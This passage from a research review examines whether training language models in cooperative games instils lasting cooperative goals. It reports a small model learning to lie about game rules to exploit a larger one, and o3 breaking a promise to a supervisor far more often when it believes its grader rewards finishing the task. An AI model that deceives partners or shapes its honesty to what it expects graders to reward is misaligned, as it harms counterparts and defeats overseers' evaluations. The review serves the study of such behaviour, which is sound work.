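The researchers selected training examples to exclude retaliation, which left out the conditional cooperation that made tit-for-tat successful. This has a drawback that did not appear in Sugarscape. Counting its multiplied rounds, the Red-Black Game is worth 25 ordinary rounds. Against a team that always defects, a team that always cooperates loses 6 × 25 = 150 points, while one that defects in return loses 75.

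### Lessons that taught pessimism

Practice in games can also make cooperation worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) put groups of four different models through a curriculum of games. The models played a three-round prisoner's dilemma in pairs, then one with four players, then a three-round public goods game, and finally a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other.

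The researchers did not change any weights. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record of play and wrote a strategic lesson, which they placed at the top of the next prompts. These are the average payoffs in the last game:

| What came before the last game | Average payoff | Compared with no curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 211.7 | |
| The short public goods game | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| All three games in random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
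| All three games in the planned order | 153.6 | −27.4% |
| All three games in the planned order, with neutral lessons | 251.1 | +18.6% |

The lessons were correct that defecting makes sense in a three-round prisoner's dilemma. But the models then applied them to a longer game with punishment, where groups without the lessons earned more by contributing. In the first round, one model called "preemptive defection" the dominant strategy and cited the earlier games. Madmoun and Lahlou call this learned pessimism and found it in 62 percent of the reasoning they examined from the full curriculum. With neutral lessons, such as advice to consider the options carefully, it appeared in less than 5 percent.

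So the written lessons caused the 27 percent loss, not the sequence of games. But neutral lessons, which contained no strategy, raised payoffs well above those of groups that had no lessons. If one bland sentence can add 39 tokens to payoffs, the exact size of the loss probably depends on wording too.

Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that they tested only one kind of curriculum, which began with games that reward defection, and that fine-tuning might give different results. The result applies most directly to agents that keep written notes about past dealings, which can be accurate about those dealings and still be bad advice for later ones.

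### Rewarding each model for its own points

Researchers who trained models to cooperate decided in advance what the models should value, but a company that trains agents to negotiate or sell may simply reward them for results. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning when two models train together and each receives its own score.

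They used three games. The first was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with its name removed and the actions relabeled A and B. In the second, players divide hats, books and balls that each player values differently. The third, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and messages. Two players divide 10 coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Each player holds a secret rock-paper-scissors hand, and the two hands determine who values the coins more, so the players have to talk to find out.

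Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy in all three games during training. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model was more cooperative before training. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins. When both players demand everything, each gets 5 coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the coins always went to the player who valued them more, each would average 50.

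Greedy behavior was more extreme when a model trained against a fixed opponent. A small Qwen model learned to exploit OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, partly by lying about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. The larger model, running with little reasoning effort, accepted this.

Piche and colleagues' result is about how easily training can remove a model's existing cooperative tendencies. They trained and tested each model in the same game, so they did not measure whether greed learned in one game spreads to another.

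### Comparing the studies

The seven studies differ in what they trained and in how far away they tested it:

| Study | Training | Test | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennant and colleagues | Moral rewards in one prisoner's dilemma | Four other matrix games with new action names | The rule against defecting on a cooperator; almost constant cooperation, even where it lowered the joint payoff |
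| Lu and colleagues | 400 worked prisoner's dilemmas for each model | Trust and ultimatum games, self-driving cars, pricing | Clear differences between the two models, but not always those their formulas imply |
| *Pedagogical Games* | Moral rewards in games made of numbers | Unrelated interactive environments | Up to 35% fewer harmful actions, after public goods games only |
| Hsing and colleagues | Arguments for cooperating in a team prisoner's dilemma | A simulated world with trade | Honest trading, mainly shown among copies of one model |
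| Madmoun and Lahlou | Written lessons from short games; no change to weights | A longer public goods game with punishment | Pessimism and 27.4% lower payoffs |
| Piche and colleagues | Each model's own points | The same game, with some new opponents | Greed, including deception of a larger model |
| Lyu and colleagues | Matrix games, other games and mathematics | General benchmarks | Skill; cooperation not measured |

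The cooperative models in this table mostly interacted with partners that were cooperative, neutral or copies of themselves. A model that will deal with strangers also has to cope with partners trained to exploit it, and Piche and colleagues designed their remedy for such partners.

### Building reciprocity into the training

To counter greed, Piche and colleagues rewarded both models in Trust-and-Split for the sum of their points, much as Tennant and colleagues did with their joint reward. The models learned to cooperate almost perfectly with each other but were defenseless against greedy ones.

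The remedy is an existing algorithm called Advantage Alignment, which the researchers adapted to language models. It works with advantages, which measure how much better a move turned out than the agent's usual result from that position. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A_t. Advantage Alignment adds a term that contains the partner's advantage from the same move, B_t:

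credit for the move = A_t + βγ × B_t × (γA_{t−1} + γ²A_{t−2} + …)

The sum in brackets records how the agent has been doing lately, with older rounds counting for less. β sets the strength of the added term, and γ sets how quickly the weight of older rounds shrinks. Suppose β = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and the agent was exploited in the only earlier round, with an advantage of −3. The bracket is then −2.7, and a move that sets the partner back by 4 gains 0.45 × (−4) × (−2.7) = 4.86 in extra credit. If the agent's advantage in the earlier round had been 2, a move that helps the partner by 4 would gain 3.24. The agent therefore learns to help partners who have treated it well and punish those who have treated it badly.

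The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Agent | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (own points) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment miss some of the gains from trust but avoid most of the losses from exploitation. When the researchers trained a new model to maximize its own reward against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned a higher reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Advantage Alignment agents played much like tit-for-tat.

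The cooperation of agents trained this way still depends on whether their partner can retaliate. When they divided hats, books and balls with a partner that always cooperated, they earned 134 points and the partner earned 103. They reciprocate in their own interest, and are closer to an agent that maximizes its own score than to one that maximizes the joint score.

The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. When the researchers used the same settings on Olmo 3 instead of Qwen, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text. Training also requires both players' rewards, which separate companies would have little reason to share, although the finished agent can play without them.

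## Does training in more varied games turn a habit into a goal?

Most of the fine-tuning studies trained a model on one kind of game, and much of what carried over looked like a habit. Varying the training could fix this. If payoffs, partners and available actions change often enough, no fixed habit will score well in every game, and only a rule based on the purpose of cooperating should survive training.

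Varied training puts the copier, the agent from the earlier example that plays tit-for-tat whatever the payoffs, at a disadvantage. Suppose that a share s of the training games use the payoffs under which the second action is best for everyone, and the rest are ordinary prisoner's dilemmas with many rounds. Two copiers playing each other each earn 3 points a round in the ordinary games and 1 in the others, or 3 − 2s on average. Two agents that read the payoffs each earn 3 and 4, or 3 + s on average. The payoff readers therefore lead by 3s points a round, which is zero when the games never vary and 0.06 when 2 percent of them do. If reading the payoffs lowers an agent's score by 0.1 points a round, as extra neurons lower fitness in some evolved networks, payoff readers outscore copiers only when s exceeds 1/30.

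But the self-interested maximizer also reads payoffs, and it makes the same choices as the joint maximizer in all of these games. To separate the two, a designer could add prisoner's dilemmas that both players know will last one round. In a population split evenly between the two types, the self-interested maximizer would average 3 points in such a game and the joint maximizer 1.5. Training in more varied games would therefore first eliminate the copier and then favor the self-interested maximizer.

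So the reply to the hopeful argument is that variety favors whatever succeeds in every environment, and pursuing the score itself may work best across them. Variety also may not produce a single rule. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* points out that a learner trained on mixed objectives can also develop conditional policies, meaning separate behaviors for separate environments, if it can tell the environments apart.

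### Cooking in a new kitchen every time

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, provide some of the best evidence that variety helps. They trained agents by self-play, in which an agent's only partner is a copy of itself, but changed the environment from episode to episode. They then paired each agent with partners it had not trained with.

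In a small test game, two agents on a grid earn 3 points a step when they stand on different green squares, and each loses 1 point per step. Pairs that always train on the same grid settle on a convention, such as "red goes up", that fails with a partner from another pair. Agents trained with random starting points and goals scored 0.931 out of 1 with new partners on a grid they had never seen. A perfect player would score 0.955, because it needs three steps to reach its square.

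The larger test used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver food together. The researchers wrote a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and trained agents with every method for 3 billion steps. Agents trained with two established methods, FCP and E3T, practiced in a single kitchen with varied or partly random partners, and both groups scored zero in 100 new kitchens. Agents trained in many kitchens could cooperate with unfamiliar partners in those new kitchens. They also beat the single-kitchen agents on the five standard layouts, which the generator had left out.

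Jha and colleagues attribute the zeros to something like a habit. An agent that always trains in one kitchen learns something like "move to the third cell from the left and interact", while an agent trained in varied kitchens learns to cook onions and deliver them. When agents trained in varied kitchens spent another 100 million steps in a single kitchen, they did better there but worse in new ones.

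The researchers also had 80 people play with the agents, 40 in each of two standard kitchens. E3T, which had trained in those kitchens, helped people score the most. But people rated the agents trained in varied kitchens as more adaptable and less frustrating, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suspect that getting out of a partner's way is a general norm that the agents learned because it helps in many kitchens.

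These results support the hopeful argument only in part, because both players always receive the same reward. Neither can gain at the other's expense, so an agent maximizing its own reward would behave exactly like one maximizing the joint reward. The kitchens vary in layout but share one set of rules and one reward function, so the training separates the movements from their purpose but never separates that purpose from the score. The results show that varied training can teach agents to work together flexibly, but not whether it can make them willing to cooperate when doing so lowers their own reward.

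### Why variety might favor pursuing the score

Biologists have an equation for how selection changes a trait, which George Price published in 1970. Leaving out changes that occur during copying, it is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is how many copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. A trait spreads if it goes together with success, whether or not it causes the success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, recovered this equation for reinforcement learning on language models, and its estimates closely tracked the changes they measured.

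Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers show some trait, and those answers earn 0.6 points on average while the rest earn 0.5. If training copied answers in proportion to their reward, the share with the trait would rise to 0.12/0.52, or 23 percent, even though nobody set out to reward it. The trait could be a motive, so training on a mix of games will spread whatever motive tends to accompany high scores across the whole mix.

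Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several models and training setups.

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, an AI attempts a task either by reasoning about how to get reward or by using skills specific to that task. It gets better at both with practice, and practice in one environment can carry over to others. Reward-seeking reasoning spreads while the AI is more skilled at it, and stops spreading when the task-specific skills catch up.

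For illustration, suppose the specific skill for any game takes 50 units of training to learn. Until then, each unit adds 0.02 to the log-odds of reward-seeking reasoning, the logarithm of the ratio between attempts with it and attempts without it. The log-odds start at −6, or about one attempt in 400. With 1,000 units of training in total:

| Training | Units per game | Rise in log-odds | Attempts with reward-seeking reasoning |
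|---|---|---|---|
| One game | 1,000 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 100 games, reasoning carries over fully | 10 | 20 | Nearly all |
| 100 games, reasoning does not carry over | 10 | 0.2 | 0.3% |

With one game, the specific skill soon catches up with general reasoning. With 100 games, none of the specific skills gets enough practice, so general reasoning keeps its advantage throughout. The last row shows how much this result depends on transfer between games.

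*Physics of RL* describes some of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, including that skill gained without thinking about reward never helps in attempts that involve thinking about it. In the comments, readers objected that motives specific to a context might make good strategies easier to find, and that reasoning about reward might take too much effort if it needs the specific skills anyway. One reader noted that arithmetic also works across many environments and has nothing to do with reward.

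That last objection matters most here, because concern for joint outcomes would also be a general strategy. In both the hopeful argument and the reply, variety weakens narrow habits, but the two differ on which broad strategy replaces them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that could lead to the highest possible score, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

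### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in a real model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its answers, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that this differs from cheating, since even a model that solves a task honestly is reward-seeking if it does so because it expects graders to catch cheats.

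Such a model looks the same as a well-intentioned one while the grader rewards what its developers want. The researchers therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's stated the reverse. The researchers avoided stating these preferences in the prompt, since the model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

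The copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. These are the rates at which two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training, broke it:

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

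The late version could look very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believed about the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also increasingly sided with the grader's style preferences during training, while its responses to other authorities changed comparatively little.

Højmark and colleagues argue that training in more varied situations, the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization, may not work against reward-seeking. The remedy works when the unintended goal earns less reward in some of the new situations, as running right did once the coin was moved. But a reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward in all of them.

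The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 experiment followed a single training run, so it shows that reward-seeking grew with more training but not whether more variety caused the growth.

### Goals that an agent learns first

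If several motives score equally well, the outcome may depend on what the agent wanted beforehand. Brown and Young studied this in mazes to predict which goals an agent would pursue outside its training.

Each maze was an 8 × 8 grid with one goal object, which had one of three colors and one of four shapes. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, and 96 more on one object and then another. They then placed all 108 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. The test objects included a new color and two new shapes, which made 276 pairs possible.

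Nothing in training had required consistent choices between objects, but the agents mostly made them. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score and modeled the chance of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs about 90 percent of the time.

Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even when the second object shared no features with the first. To predict such effects, Brown and Young simulated training with only ten hidden variables, one for each color or shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. In a simplified version of the simulation, training raises the values of an object's features until they add up to a fixed target.

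Suppose the target value is 4 and all features are learned equally fast. An agent trained to reach a red cross learns to value red at 2 and crosses at 2. It then trains on a red ring, which starts at 2 because it is red. Training splits the remaining 2 points equally between red and ring, so red rises to 3 and ring to 1, while cross stays at 2. A red cross is now worth 5 and a red ring 4. Given both, the agent would choose the cross about 73 percent of the time, although it trained on the ring more recently.

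The full method, fitted only to agents trained in one stage, also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences.

The agents that had trained on more distinct features later pursued more kinds of object, but they showed no sign of a more abstract aim behind these separate preferences.

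### From mazes to cooperation

In the mazes, the agents' preference for crosses persisted through a second stage of training with only a ring, but that stage never penalized the preference. Training a model to maximize its own points in a prisoner's dilemma does penalize cooperating, and Piche and colleagues found that such training made previously cooperative models greedy. The preference for crosses may have persisted only because training didn't penalize it, so the maze result doesn't establish that a model that learns to cooperate early would keep that goal through later training.

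The goals in the mazes also differ in kind from cooperation. A cross is visible, and an agent can value its shape and color separately and add the two values. A good joint outcome has no fixed appearance, because the action that produces it depends on the payoffs and on what the partner does. The mazes had no partner and no conflict of interest. Brown and Young also used one type of network, one learning algorithm and one random seed per agent, and they note that goals in other settings may not break down into features whose values add up.

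### What the training set would need

For selection to favor concern for joint outcomes, the training games would have to make each rival rule lose points somewhere:

| Game to include | Rule that it penalizes |
|---|---|
| The usual cooperative action makes everyone worse off | Copying the partner, or always cooperating |
| A known last round, scored on the players' total | Self-interest |
| A gift that costs the giver more than it gives the receiver, scored on the total | Generosity regardless of the result |
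| A deal that helps the players but harms outsiders more, scored on everyone's total | Concern for the players alone |

Some existing training sets lack these cases. The Game Generator that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used contains only transfers in which the receiver gains more than the giver loses. Training on the public goods games in *Pedagogical Games* reduced harmful actions elsewhere, but a model could do well in many such games simply by contributing.

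Even a set with all four kinds of game can never favor an agent that cares about the joint outcome over one that pursues the score. When the score always equals the joint outcome, both agents act the same way and score the same. Adding a game where the score and the outcome differ doesn't help, because the agent that pursues the score does better in that game by definition.

Small scoring errors then matter a great deal. Suppose a model starts out nine times as likely to act from concern for the outcome as from pursuit of the score. With perfect scoring, that ratio stays the same however long training lasts. But suppose occasional errors give pursuit of the score a slight edge, worth 0.01 in log-odds per unit of training. After 500 units, the odds of pursuing the score have grown by a factor of e⁵ (about 148), making it about 16 times as likely as concern. Real training follows similar equations,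 at least roughly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) fitted one to a single run, and the equation's predictions of how much each part of the reward would rise correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

Something other than the score must therefore break the tie. One candidate is the model's starting point, so it matters whether early goals persist. Another is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the behavior that a flawed score rewards, so that a model behaving that way is still following instructions. Højmark and colleagues report that this helps only partly.

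OpenAI has built training conversations to test traits such as fairness and concern for human welfare under pressure or competing incentives, and reports evidence that training on beneficial behavior carries over to other settings. Such conversations are closer to the table above than most matrix games. But if a grader scores them, a model could learn to show concern because it expects a reward for doing so. To check, researchers could make one copy of the trained model believe that the grader rewards joint gains and another believe that it rewards individual gains, then have both play games that neither has seen. A model that cares about joint outcomes should play the same way in both cases.
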